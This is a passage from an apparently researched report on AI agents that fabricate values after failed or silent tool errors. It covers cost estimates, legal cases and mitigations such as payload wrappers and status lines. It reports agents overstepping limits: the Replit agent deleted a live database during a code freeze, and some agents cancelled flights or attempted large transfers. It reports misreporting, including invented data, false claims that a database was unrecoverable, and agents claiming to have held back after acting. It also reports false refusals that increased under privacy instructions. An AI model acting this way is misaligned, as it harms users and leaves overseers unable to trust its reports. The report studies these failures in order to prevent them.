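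Gurram found the same weakness in a panel of three models that saw only the agent's answer and a description of the task. The panel marked answers wrong at nearly the same rate whether the first tool call contained the planted error (69.7%) or was intact (67.2%).

People given the same limited information also made mistakes. Three annotators labelled 100 of Gurram's runs and agreed unanimously on 91. A program that recomputed the correct tool results could check 85 of the runs, and its verdicts differed from the annotators' majority on 18. The recomputed data supported the program in 16 of these cases and were unclear in the other two. In eight of the 18, the agent had called no tool but had described a plausible result, which the annotators accepted. In four others, they marked a correct refusal as wrong, such as when an agent declined to book a slot that was already taken.

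These annotators were labelling data, with none of their own money at stake, and they never saw the payloads. A buyer who knows the part might well spot a strange price. But the buyer usually has the same information as the annotators, a fluent answer and a rough idea of the task, and probably less time. The annotators also agreed strongly with each other, which is a reason not to treat a second signature as proof. Two people who can't see the payload may both approve the same invented price.

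### How many bad actions to expect

A company can estimate its exposure by multiplying the chances at each step:

expected bad actions = lookups × failure rate × unsignalled share × fabrication rate × share not caught

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 lookups a day and 1% of them fail. Of those 100 failures, 60% report success, which leaves 60. The model invents a value in 18.8% of these, and a check catches 90% of the invented values:

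10,000 × 0.01 × 0.60 × 0.188 × 0.10 = 1.128

That comes to about 11 invented values and one bad action a day, or roughly 400 bad actions a year.

The 18.8% is the only input that comes from an experiment. It is the average for the six unsignalled failures under the company-style prompt of Sethi and colleagues. The other inputs are assumptions that a company should replace with its own measurements. The 18.8% is high for this purpose because it counts unfaithful refusals and relayed text such as "[REDACTED]", which an order tool would reject. Only one of the 97 dishonest answers was an unfaithful refusal, so relayed text raises the rate more. With the 8.1% rate for empty results, the same calculation gives about five invented values a day and one bad action every two days.

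The formula also leaves out the 40 signalled failures a day, because Gemini 2.5 Flash answered them all honestly under that prompt. In the longer tasks that Kaynar and colleagues used, agents fabricated in 6% to 15% of runs after an explicit error. At a rate of 10%, the signalled failures would add four invented values a day.

The catch rate is the least reliable figure. A format check might catch every garbled value and no plausible ones, so a company that tests it only on garbled values will think it catches every invented value. If the check were a model that caught 72% of the invented values, as GPT-4o did with the raw figures in Singh and Pawar's experiment, about three bad actions a day would get through instead of one.

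The formula can also overcount bad actions, because it counts every action based on an invented value as bad, even if the guess is harmless. For example, an invented price leads to a wrong purchase only if the true price would have changed the decision.

### When acting on a value pays

Whether an agent should act on an uncertain value depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Let *G* be the gain if the value is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong, and *p* the probability that it is right. If doing nothing gains and loses nothing, acting pays on average when:

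*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* > 0

Rearranging this as in the scoring rule for test answers, with money in place of points, shows that the agent should act only when:

*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*)

If a correct order gains $50 and a wrong one loses $5,000, the threshold for acting is 5,000/5,050, or 99.0%. An agent that is 95% sure should hold back, because acting would lose $202.50 on average (0.95 × $50 − 0.05 × $5,000).

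Usually the agent can also check the value first, for example by querying another price source. If a reliable check costs *c*, checking is better than acting immediately when (1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *c*. With a $5,000 loss and a $2 check, the agent should check unless it is more than 99.96% sure of the value.

An invented value rarely comes with a probability attached, but a guess made from a null payload falls far short of 99%.

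### Actions that cannot be undone

Irreversibility raises *L*. If the company can cancel a wrong order for $20, the loss is $20 and the threshold falls to 20/70, or 29%, so acting on a reasonable estimate may be fine. Once the parts have shipped, the loss may be $5,000 and the threshold 99%. The same order can go from cancellable to shipped within a day, and a silent fallback lets that time pass without alerting anyone.

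The agents tested by Liu and colleagues did not seem more cautious when a task involved changing something, such as sending money or deleting a file. They correctly held back in 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. Seven models cancelled a traveller's flight before they noticed that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In 115 runs (2.6%), the agent acted and then claimed to have held back. Three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

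Failures also tend to happen together. If 10,000 lookups are spread evenly over 24 hours, about 417 happen each hour. If the price service returns null with a success status for one hour, the model would invent about 78 values at the 18.8% rate, and a check that catches 90% would let through about eight bad actions. A human buyer would probably stop and call someone after the third missing price. An agent that starts each order with no memory of earlier failures may make the same mistake all hour.

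The formula is based on one action per invented value, but a false price saved in a shared database can affect every order for that part until someone corrects it. The price service may be working again when later orders are placed, and none of those orders will involve a failed call.

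## Documented cases and who bore the loss

As of October 2026, no company or court appears to have confirmed a trade or payment made on a price that a language model invented after a failed lookup. In the public cases, either software failed but the model invented no figure, or the model stated something false but nobody has reported a failed tool call.

| Case | What failed | What happened next | Who bore the loss | Best evidence |
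|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, 2025 | Queries came back empty, cause unknown | The agent deleted a live database and said recovery was impossible | The customer, with a promised refund | Company statement, for the deletion only |
| Gemini CLI, 2025 | A command to create a folder | The agent moved files as if the folder existed | The user | Named user |
| Lobstar Wilde, 2026 | The agent's session crashed | The agent gave away 52 million tokens | The agent's owner | The owner's own account |
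| Company metrics, 2025–26 | Nothing reported | Managers and a board relied on false figures | The company, if the story is true | Anonymous post |
| Quoine v B2C2, trades of 2017 | An exchange's supply of market prices | A preset price took over | The exchange | Court ruling |
| Moffatt v Air Canada, tickets of 2022 | Nothing reported | A chatbot misstated the refund policy | The airline | Tribunal ruling |

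### Confirmed by the company: Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an AI agent that builds and runs software from requests in plain English. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build an app and had ordered a freeze on all changes. During the freeze, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a public post and called it unacceptable.

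According to SaaStr, the agent "panicked" after database queries came back empty, then ran the destructive commands. If that is right, an empty result led to an action nobody wanted, much as the null price did in the purchasing example. But The Stack reports that the word "panicked" came from the agent, and a model's later explanation of its own behaviour is only more generated text. Nobody has said whether the queries failed or there was nothing to find. The Stack also notes that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

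The agent also invented records, according to Lemkin. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his complaint, made shortly before he discovered the deletion, that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. He later described a database of 4,000 fictional people. No account mentions a failed tool call behind the invented data. Masad's statement covers only the deletion, so the evidence for the invented records comes from Lemkin alone.

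The agent's most dangerous false statement came afterwards, when it told Lemkin that it had destroyed every earlier version of the database, so he could not roll it back. He recovered the data anyway. SaaStr explains that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. It answered without that information, which is close to a silent fallback, although nobody has reported a failed lookup. A customer who believed the answer might have abandoned recoverable records.

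Nobody has published a total for the loss. Lemkin's usage charges had reached $607.70 in three and a half days, on top of a $25 monthly plan, but he was happy with the work at that point. NDTV reports that Masad promised to refund him "for the trouble", without giving an amount. Replit then separated its development databases from live ones, so that an agent experimenting with an app would no longer work on customers' data.

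### Reported by those involved: lost files and a token transfer

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, runs commands on the user's computer. Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, asked it to move the files from his coding experiments into a new folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the command to create the folder failed, and the agent reportedly carried on as if it had worked.

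A command to move a file into a folder that does not exist may instead rename the file, giving it the name intended for the folder. Each later file gets the same name and overwrites the one before it, so only one of Gupta's files survived.

This is the recent case most similar to the purchase of 400 parts. A call failed, the agent treated the failure as a success, and it then did something it could not undo. But it made up the existence of a folder rather than a figure, so this is a case of false success. Gupta bore the loss himself, and no source gives its value. The evidence is his own report on GitHub, where he described himself as a product manager and not a developer, according to Slashdot. His explanation of the cause therefore deserves some caution.

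The Lobstar Wilde case involved far more money, at least on paper. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the developer pashpashpash describes giving the agent Lobstar Wilde a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet holding $50,000. A stranger created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent began buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token at a time and sending it to people who begged for money online.

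Then the agent's session crashed. One tool call contained a name that exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit, and the provider rejected every later request that included it. The developer had to start a new session. The agent could read transcripts of its earlier behaviour, but it had never saved a note that it already owned 52 million tokens.

In the new session, someone asked for about $320, supposedly to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 of the token, checked its balance, mistook the 52 million tokens there for the ones it had just bought, and sent them all.

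The tool worked and returned the true balance, but the agent drew a false conclusion from it, so this case only resembles a silent fallback. The technical failure came earlier and produced an error message, which the developer read. The agent had lost the history of the balance, which would have shown that most of the tokens were there before the purchase.

The $450,000 figure also overstates the damage. SolanaFloor reports that the recipient sold the tokens for only about $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers for that many tokens at once. The developer had not paid for the tokens. The publicity brought in trading fees, and by the end of the day the wallet held more than $300,000, according to pashpashpash. He writes under a pseudonym, but anyone can check the transfer on the public blockchain, so there is stronger evidence that it happened than for why it happened.

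### Anonymous: invented figures in the boardroom

One unconfirmed story would, if true, be more relevant than any of these cases. Soha, a Vietnamese news site, retells a Reddit post by an employee whose company introduced an agent in November to answer executives' questions about internal metrics. According to the post, everyone liked it for three months. The vice-president of sales adjusted sales territories based on its figures, and the finance chief presented some of them to the board.

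Then someone asked the employee to double-check one number. He found that some figures came from the wrong period, some mixed up products, and some had no basis. The company began reviewing its fourth-quarter decisions and brought in its lawyers. The employee says he had asked for validation at the start and was told he was slowing down innovation.

Soha's account names no company and gives no cost, and some readers doubted it. Even if it is accurate, it may not involve silent fallback, because it doesn't report a failed tool call. A figure from the wrong period could have come from a stale payload or a badly written query, and the figures with no basis could have come from an agent that never queried anything.

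### When a preset price took over: Quoine v B2C2

The clearest record of a fallback price causing bad trades comes from a dispute that did not involve a language model. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore that let customers trade ether for bitcoin. It also placed many of the orders on the exchange itself, using a program that collected prices from other exchanges and set its own close to them.

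In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and failed to update every part of its system to match. Its trading program could no longer collect outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders, and very few ether orders were left on the exchange.

One of the customers was B2C2, a trading firm whose software set prices from that list. When the list held too little data, the software used a fallback price that a programmer had fixed in advance, and offered to sell ether at 10 bitcoin each. That was about 250 times the market price of roughly 0.04 bitcoin.

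Normally nobody would have accepted B2C2's price. But some other customers had traded with borrowed money, and with so few orders left, Quoine's software calculated that they no longer had enough collateral. It automatically closed their positions by buying ether at the best available price, which was B2C2's. In 15 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, compared with about 12 bitcoin at the market price.

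Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades. B2C2 sued, because Quoine's terms said that a filled order was irreversible. The Singapore International Commercial Court found for B2C2 in 2019, and in February 2020 the Court of Appeal upheld the finding of breach of contract by four judges to one. (It overturned a separate finding that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for B2C2.)

Quoine's main defence was mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side didn't know but should have, and behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on what someone knew or should have known, but programs had made these contracts with no person watching.

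The majority reasoned that these programs were deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produced the same output. Because such a program has no knowledge, the judges looked to the programmer who had written B2C2's software. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept 10 bitcoin, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. They concluded that he was not.

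They also held that the customers had made the wrong kind of mistake. The customers' assumption that the exchange would always trade near the market price was an error about how the exchange worked, not about the terms of the trades.

Lord Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He thought the legal test should be what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought of these trades on learning of them. Any such trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. On that view, the programmer's thoughts when he wrote the software matter much less, and B2C2 had no good claim to a windfall from a breakdown. Most people would probably agree, although the majority's rule gives traders more certainty that a completed trade will stand.

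### What the ruling means for whoever sets a fallback

The exchange whose data failed ended up liable to B2C2, the firm whose fallback price took over. B2C2 won partly because its programmer had a defensible reason for the price he chose. A firm that set an extreme price in the hope of exploiting other people's malfunctions would be in a weaker position, so the reason for a fallback value is worth recording.

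Quoine had published a risk statement saying that it might cancel trades made at an aberrant price, but the courts found that the statement was not part of its contract with B2C2. A company that wants to undo its agent's errors needs a contract that gives it the right to do so.

B2C2's preset price also favoured B2C2, since 10 bitcoin per ether is a very high price for a seller. A price that a language model invents doesn't reliably favour the model's owner. If the purchasing agent invents a price of $4.18 for a part and places an order at the supplier's listed price of $6.90, its owner has to pay the higher price. The majority's reasoning would probably not help the owner, because a buyer's false belief about what the goods cost resembles the customers' false belief about how the exchange worked.

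The outcome can be different when the supplier knows about the error. In Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall (2005), an online shop had listed printers worth S$3,854 for S$66, and the buyers had ordered more than a thousand between them. The same Court of Appeal held the contracts void because the buyers knew that the price was a mistake. Similarly, if the purchasing agent invents a price of $418 for the $6.90 part and offers to pay it, a supplier who realises that the price is a mistake and rushes to accept might not be able to keep the money.

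It is less clear how a court would apply the majority's test to the agent itself. A judge could ask why someone at B2C2 chose the number 10, but no person chose the agent's figure of $4.18, and the same model might produce $4.35 on the next run. A court could instead ask what whoever deployed the agent knew about its tendency to guess. Quoine v B2C2 does not settle the point, because it concerned programs that did exactly what their programmers had written.

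### A chatbot's false promise: Moffatt v Air Canada

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied for a partial refund, which the airline refused.

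Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used misleading words and offered him a $200 coupon. He took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a remarkable submission.

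In February 2024 the tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning it carelessly gave false information to someone who reasonably relied on it. The chatbot's answer included a link to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason a customer should check one part of a company's website against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 including interest and fees.

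The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. It may not have been a language model, and nothing suggests that a lookup had failed. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply naturally to a silent fallback. A bank customer who receives an invented balance sees only the bank's answer, and one who overdraws because of it could argue that the bank should have taken more care. Showing that its balance service had timed out would probably not help the bank, since it was in a far better position than the customer to know about the failure.

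### Laws on automated errors

A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, bars the argument that Air Canada seemed to be making. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. The injured person still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still dispute whether it caused the harm or could have foreseen it.

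In contract law, an agent's orders bind its owner by default. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, automated systems can form a contract even if no person was aware of it or reviewed it. The Act lets an individual cancel a mistake made while dealing with someone else's automated system, if that system offered no chance to prevent or correct it. This helps a shopper who types 11 instead of 1, but it doesn't clearly help a company whose own agent ordered parts at the wrong price.

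The UN trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, went further in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. Under one provision, the other party may not rely on an automated action that the system's owner could not reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the owner did not expect it. This is much nearer to Lord Mance's approach than to the majority's. It would cover an agent's offer of $418 for a $6.90 part, but an order for 400 parts at the list price would look normal to the supplier. The model law has force only in countries that enact it.

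New European rules on defective products will cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They provide compensation for injury, damaged property and the loss of data not used professionally. Someone who lost private files as Gupta did might have a claim. The rules exclude purely financial losses, so a company that overpaid for parts would have no claim under them.

The owner of a purchasing agent will usually bear the loss when the agent invents a price. The owner may try to recover some of the loss from the software vendor, but success will depend mostly on their contract.

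### Whether anyone would notice, or say so

Such purchases might be very rare, but the absence of a confirmed case would not be surprising even if they were fairly common. The incidents that became public were hard to miss: an empty database, vanished files, a huge transfer that anyone could look up, and trades at 250 times the market price. But an accounts department billed $6.90 for a part instead of $4.18 would probably assume that the supplier had raised its price.

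Even a company that spots the error may misdescribe it. If it has deleted the log, or nobody thinks to check the log for the null payload, the company records the incident as "the AI hallucinated". The two developers described earlier, whose agents invented a status report and a test diagnosis, worked out what had happened because they had built the systems and could inspect them.

Lack of disclosure also makes cases hard to document. A company that wastes $2,760 of its own money has no reason to tell the public and rarely has a duty to. If a customer loses money instead, the company usually finds it cheaper to pay than to argue. For example, there would have been no ruling if Moffatt had accepted the $200 coupon.

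Software vendors hear about many problems that never become public incidents. Practically Networked reports that a user called Joe said Google's Gemini had falsely claimed to have saved his medical data. He reported it through Google's reward programme for security flaws, and Google replied that the behaviour was "one of the most common issues reported". The reply doesn't show how many of those reports involved a failed tool, or whether anyone lost money, but it suggests that the published cases are a small and unrepresentative sample.

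A company that keeps full logs can check whether its own agents may have invented prices by searching for orders whose price doesn't appear in any earlier tool result.

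## Making the failure visible

By searching old logs, the company finds an invented price only after it has paid for the parts. To catch it sooner, the company has to make the failed lookup visible while the agent is still working. Software can check the payload before the model reads it, and the company can require the model to state in a fixed format whether the lookup worked.

### A wrapper that checks each payload

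A wrapper is a short function that sits between a tool and the model. The `get_price` function shown earlier was a harmful one, because it turned a timeout into a null price with a success status. This one does the opposite:

```
function checked_price(part):
    try:
        reply = price_service.lookup(part)
    catch any error:
        log(error)
        return failure(part, "the lookup failed")

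    item = reply.data
    if item is null or item has no price:            # required field
        return failure(part, "the reply has no price")
    if item.price is not a number:                   # type
        return failure(part, "the price is unreadable")
    if item.price is under half or over double
       the last price paid for the part:             # plausible range
        return failure(part, "the price looks wrong")
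    if item has no date or is over 24 hours old:     # age
        return failure(part, "the price is out of date")
    if reply.rows_received < reply.rows_total:       # completeness
        return failure(part, "the price list is cut short")

    return {"status": "ok", "price": item.price,
            "source": "price_service", "as_of": item.date}

function failure(part, reason):
    return {"status": "error",
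            "message": "No usable price for " + part + ": " + reason,
            "try_instead": ["backup_price_feed"]}
```

The null payload behind the $4.18 price fails the required-field test, "#Zx!!" and "[REDACTED]" fail the type test, and the $4.55 price from 2023 fails the age test. Completeness matters when a supplier charges less per unit for larger orders, because a list that stops early may omit the price for 400 units. The error message leaves out the rejected value so the model can't repeat it.

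A wrapper can test only what the service returns. If a service returns 1,000 rows without giving the total, the wrapper can't test whether they are complete. Wrappers can also lose data. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) confirmed 91 silent failures in 15 scientific tools that agents reach through a collection called ToolUniverse. It traced 52 to the tools' programming interfaces and 25 to the wrappers. For example, the wrapper for ClinVar, a public archive of genetic variants, dropped a field showing which submissions counted towards a variant's overall classification. The tests targeted suspected faults, so the counts don't show how common such failures are.

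An empty list is harder to judge than a missing price, because a customer may really have no unpaid invoices. When a search returns nothing, the wrapper could search for a record that is known to exist. If that also returns nothing, the service is probably broken. This check wouldn't have caught the people search that returned zero records for "vice_president", because that service was working but didn't recognise the term.

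Some tools return ordinary text instead of labelled fields. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) describes a component for these called Silent Error Review, which uses a prompt to find replies such as "Service under maintenance" that arrive with a success code. The paper also lists "No results found" as a failure, so a company would need to check how the component handles searches that correctly find nothing.

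### What an explicit error should change

With their company-style prompt, Sethi and colleagues found dishonest answers after 18.8% of unsignalled failures and none of the signalled ones. A wrapper that converts every unsignalled failure into an explicit error should bring the rate close to zero without any change to the model, if the model treats the wrapper's error message like a timeout. The researchers predict this but leave the test to future work.

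Other experiments also found that models handle explicit failures better than hidden ones. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with many tools, agents reused the bad value in 42.2% of follow-up steps after a hidden failure and in none after an explicit one. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) broke tools in 24 multi-step tasks and recorded whether six models treated the result as a problem. They did in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and in 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value.

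These comparisons involve different kinds of fault, so the error message may not explain the whole gap. Kaynar and colleagues came closer to isolating the message's effect by changing only the payload. Replacing misleading partial data with an explicit message cut fabrication to 16.0% of runs, as reported earlier. It also raised correct answers from 42.0% to 60.5%, presumably because agents that knew the data were missing looked for them elsewhere.

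But the researchers already knew which payloads were bad, whereas a wrapper has to detect them. The remaining 16.0% also suggests that an explicit error may not end fabrication in longer tasks.

For *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) built software that does detect bad payloads. It learns rules from ordinary runs, such as which fields a tool always returns, which numbers are always positive and which date always comes first. When a payload breaks a rule, the software attaches a warning and a list of other tools that might help. Unlike the wrapper above, it leaves the suspect payload in place, and the agent may ignore the warning.

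One study used 80 difficult workflows with hidden faults to test warnings based on payload checks. Across four models, agents completed 28.1% of the tasks with the warnings and 10.9% without them. The study counted completed tasks, so an agent that reported a failure scored no better than one that invented a value. The result shows that checking payloads can help agents recover, but not how much it reduces silent fallback.

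Without the list of other tools, agents did no better than with no warning at all, and extra detail about the fault made no detectable difference. This is a good reason to include `try_instead` in the error message, but an agent with no other tool to try still needs the message to report the failure truthfully.

The rules also missed many unfamiliar faults. When the researchers used faults based on a published list of real incidents, the software detected only 46% of those its learned rules didn't cover, and task completion did not change. A wrapper can also miss faults that its tests don't cover. For example, if the price service itself returns $4.18 for a $6.90 part, with today's date, the price passes every test.

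Sethi and colleagues propose sending the same failed payloads to the same model with and without a wrapper and counting the invented values. Nobody appears to have published that exact experiment.

### A line that says whether retrieval worked

A company that can't change its tools can still instruct the model to report whether retrieval worked. Sethi and colleagues instructed the model to begin every answer with either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`. The model had to choose FAILED if the tool returned no usable value, and the instruction listed examples such as an error, a null and a redacted placeholder.

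They compared this with two instructions that told the model to verify the payload but gave it no status to report. One replaced the existing instruction to base answers on the tool's output, and the other appeared alongside it.

| Change to the company-style prompt | Dishonest answers out of 688 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 14.10% |
| Verification added | 45 | 6.54% |
| Verification replaces the existing instruction | 31 | 4.51% |
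| Status line added | 6 | 0.87% |

Adding the status line changed 92 answers from dishonest to honest and one from honest to dishonest. The researchers chose it from five candidates using half of their 16 fictional systems, then tested it once on the other half, so the result is less likely to be luck. Which of the two verification instructions performed better changed under another test procedure, so the results give little reason to prefer either.

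The result fits the researchers' argument that models need an approved alternative to answering. But the instruction also includes examples of failed payloads, which might help on their own. Testing the examples without the status line would separate the two explanations.

The same instruction also helped when the researchers added it to the prompts of three agent frameworks:

| Framework | Dishonest without the line | Dishonest with the line |
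|---|---|---|
| CrewAI (eight systems not used to choose the instruction) | 28.29% | 6.09% |
| LlamaIndex | 13.41% | 3.56% |
| smolagents | 12.06% | 5.81% |

The improvement was smaller than with the company-style prompt, especially for smolagents, whose rate only halved. A company should therefore measure the effect in its own application before relying on the 0.87% figure.

Ordinary software can read the status line and stop an order. Between 99.69% and 99.89% of answers marked FAILED were honest. When the model left the line out, it fabricated in 45.8% to 49.1% of cases, so the software should treat a missing line as a failure:

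```
if the first line is "retrieval_status: OK":
    send the answer to the remaining checks
else:
    hold the order and alert a buyer
```

Developers often ask for a format in the prompt without enforcing it in code. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of how agent software handles model replies, gives the example of TradingAgents. Its prompt asks for at most eight market indicators with exact names, but its code checks only that the reply contains a tool call. Similarly, a status line would not keep the order tool from acting on an invented answer if no program read it.

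Even if FAILED is reliable, OK may not be, and the purchasing agent places its order when the status line reads OK. Every payload in the benchmark had failed, so OK was never the right status. The results therefore don't show how often OK is correct in normal use, or how often the model would write FAILED above a valid price.

The model also chooses the status based on the same payload that may have misled it. The instruction's examples don't include an old price or half a table, and a model that accepts either as a valid result would mistakenly write OK. Even when the model correctly writes FAILED, it can add a false explanation below, such as a privacy policy that doesn't exist. That would still mislead the customer, but the operator's software would at least record a failed retrieval.

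### An evidence contract

Zhu and colleagues tested a longer format, which they call an evidence contract. It requires four fields: STATUS, EVIDENCE, LIMITATION and NEXT ACTION. The purchasing agent might fill them in like this:

```
STATUS: Not completed
EVIDENCE: The price service returned null for part 7731
LIMITATION: I do not know the unit price, so I placed no order
NEXT ACTION: Try the backup price feed or ask the supplier
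```

The researchers compared the contract with their baseline instruction and with a plain transparency instruction, which asked the model not to make unsupported claims, to say what had gone wrong, and to suggest a next step.

| Outcome | Baseline | Transparency instruction | Evidence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Invented detail | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
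| Useful reply | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

The transparency instruction worked much better on some models than others. It reduced the false success rate from 34.0% to 3.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for Nemotron Super 3. With the contract, no model had a false success rate above 2.0%.

The contract may help because a STATUS field gives the model a truthful alternative when a user demands a "yes" or "no". But Zhu and colleagues changed the wording, rules and layout together without testing each separately, so it is unclear whether a STATUS field alone would have worked as well.

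The test also included no scenarios in which the tool succeeded, so a model that always reported failure would have avoided every false success. In real use, that model would tell customers that completed orders had not gone through. The people who scored the replies didn't see which instruction the model had received, but they could have recognised the contract from its four fields.

The contract has not been tested on failures that the tool does not report. An agent that received only half the rows of a sales table could enter their total under EVIDENCE and list nothing under LIMITATION, because it had no sign that rows were missing.

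### Instructions to be honest, careful or safe

Asking for honesty without a fixed format helps less. Kaynar and colleagues' instruction never to make up a value reduced fabrication only from 17.3% to 13.7% of runs across all faults, and the share of correct answers barely changed (45.6% to 44.9%).

| Fault | Fabrication without the instruction | Fabrication with it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission denied | 15% | 6% |
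| Login required | 13% | 7% |
| Network error | 14% | 10% |
| Partial data | 38% | 40% |

The instruction helped most when the agent could see an error, because an agent can't report a gap it hasn't noticed.

Kraishan found no benefit from instructing models to look for problems. Two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, one with extended reasoning and one without, received an extra line telling them to check after every call whether the result was as expected. They detected plausible wrong values in 60.6% of runs without the line and 59.6% with it.

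This looks inconsistent with the verification instructions of Sethi and colleagues, which cut dishonest answers by more than half. The payloads probably explain the difference. A model that looks carefully at a null or "[REDACTED]" can see that the value is missing. Kraishan's faults included numbers that were wrong by 20% to 60%, which a model can't recognize as wrong unless it has something to compare them with. Kraishan's agents also had to check results in the middle of a longer task. The study supports validating each value in software as it enters the agent's context.

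General safety instructions can make a model's explanation for a failure worse. Singh repeated the test of four models with an added instruction to "always prioritize user privacy and data security" and not to share restricted information. Unfaithful refusals rose from 1 of 396 answers (0.25%) to 15 of 380 (3.95%), and the rate rose for all four models.

Nine of the 15 false refusals concerned medical records. The others involved contracts, user profiles and staff records, and none involved financial or operational tools. The models seem to have assumed that a privacy rule applied because the subject was sensitive. Singh's prompt did prohibit sharing restricted information, but nothing identified these records as restricted.

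A company that handles medical records needs privacy instructions, but it can state which records are restricted and who may see them, and have the wrapper return an explicit reason when a lookup fails. Nobody has tested whether this would prevent these refusals, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no false reasons after explicit errors under the company-style prompt. That prompt had no such safety wording.

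### The cost of false alarms

A check that stops bad payloads will also stop some good ones. The wrapper above rejects any price more than double the last one paid. If a shortage pushes a part's price from $3 to $6.90, a manager who asks for the current price will be told that no usable price exists.

False alarms can outnumber real failures even when a check is accurate, because most lookups succeed. Panthi and Abdelfattah's detector caught 79.6% of hidden faults and flagged 1.39% of good payloads. An earlier version that checked only the payload's format caught 55% of faults and flagged 18% of good payloads.

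Take the agent from the earlier estimate, which makes 10,000 lookups a day. Of these, 9,900 succeed and 60 fail while reporting success. If both checks performed as they did in the experiments, a day would look like this:

| Check | Hidden failures caught | Good payloads rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rules | 48 of 60 | 138 of 9,900 |
| Format only | 33 of 60 | 1,782 of 9,900 |

Even with the learned rules, only about a quarter of the alarms would be real. Whether that is acceptable depends on the cost of each false alarm and the loss from each bad order. The check pays for itself when:

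cost per false alarm < (invented values prevented × loss per bad order) ÷ false alarms

At the 18.8% rate, the model would have invented about nine values from the 48 failures that the learned rules catch. If a bad order loses $5,000, the rules save money as long as each of their 138 false alarms costs less than about $326 (9 × $5,000 ÷ 138). If the company can cancel a bad order for $20, that limit falls to $1.30. For the format check, the limits are about $17 and 7 cents.

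These limits favor the checks because they assume that every invented value leads to a bad order and that an error message always prevents one. Even so, they show that a check's worth depends on the response to an alarm. Either check could be worthwhile if the response is to query a second price feed, which might cost a fraction of a cent, but not if a buyer has to phone the supplier 1,782 times a day.

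More precise tests also reduce false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared rules for stopping an agent's database update when something had changed since the agent last read the data. All the changes in the table were harmless, so an ideal rule would have stopped none of the updates.

| The rule stops the update if | Harmless changes that stopped an update |
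|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% |
| The record has changed | 80% |
| The update no longer meets its safety conditions | 0% |

The same reasoning applies to the age of a price. If a supplier guarantees its prices until the end of the month, the wrapper should test that date instead of rejecting every price older than 24 hours. But a precise test protects only against the conditions that someone thought to include. The most precise rule did not catch any of the five extra hazards outside the declared conditions.

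Zheng and colleagues also found that updates were safer when the software kept track of versions itself. When the check relied on a version number copied out by the model, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe updates because some models wrote the wrong number, compared with none when the software used its own record. For the same reason, a wrapper should take a price's date from the service, not from the model's answer.

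Models raise false alarms even without an added check. In Kraishan's experiment, they reported a problem in 26.8% of the fault-free runs where the call being examined had succeeded. A company should therefore test any new wrapper or instruction on working tools as well as broken ones, and count how many good answers are lost because of the change.

Customers may not appreciate an assistant that reports its failures. If one company's purchasing assistant sometimes says it has no price and a competitor's always gives one, even if it has to invent it, the competitor's looks better until customers are invoiced for a different amount. A company can reduce this disadvantage by showing the last confirmed price with its date, clearly marked as unsuitable for an order, and by keeping its strictest checks for actions that are hard to undo.

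The raters in Zhu and colleagues' study found honest failure reports useful as long as they offered a next step. But the raters could see the record of the failed tool call, while a customer choosing between two assistants sees only that one of them gave a price.

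## Checking values before an action is taken

A wrapper can miss a bad payload, and a model can write `retrieval_status: OK` above an invented price. The last chance to catch the invented $4.18 price is after the model decides to buy but before the order goes out. At that point a program can check where the price came from, ask the supplier for the current one, or place the order on terms that make a wrong price harmless.

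### Tracing each value to a payload

A provenance check is a program that tests whether each value in an answer or an order is grounded, meaning that the value appears in a payload or that the program can recompute it from values that do. The $4.18 price fails because the price tool returned only a null. The $1,672 total also fails because the program has no price to multiply by 400.

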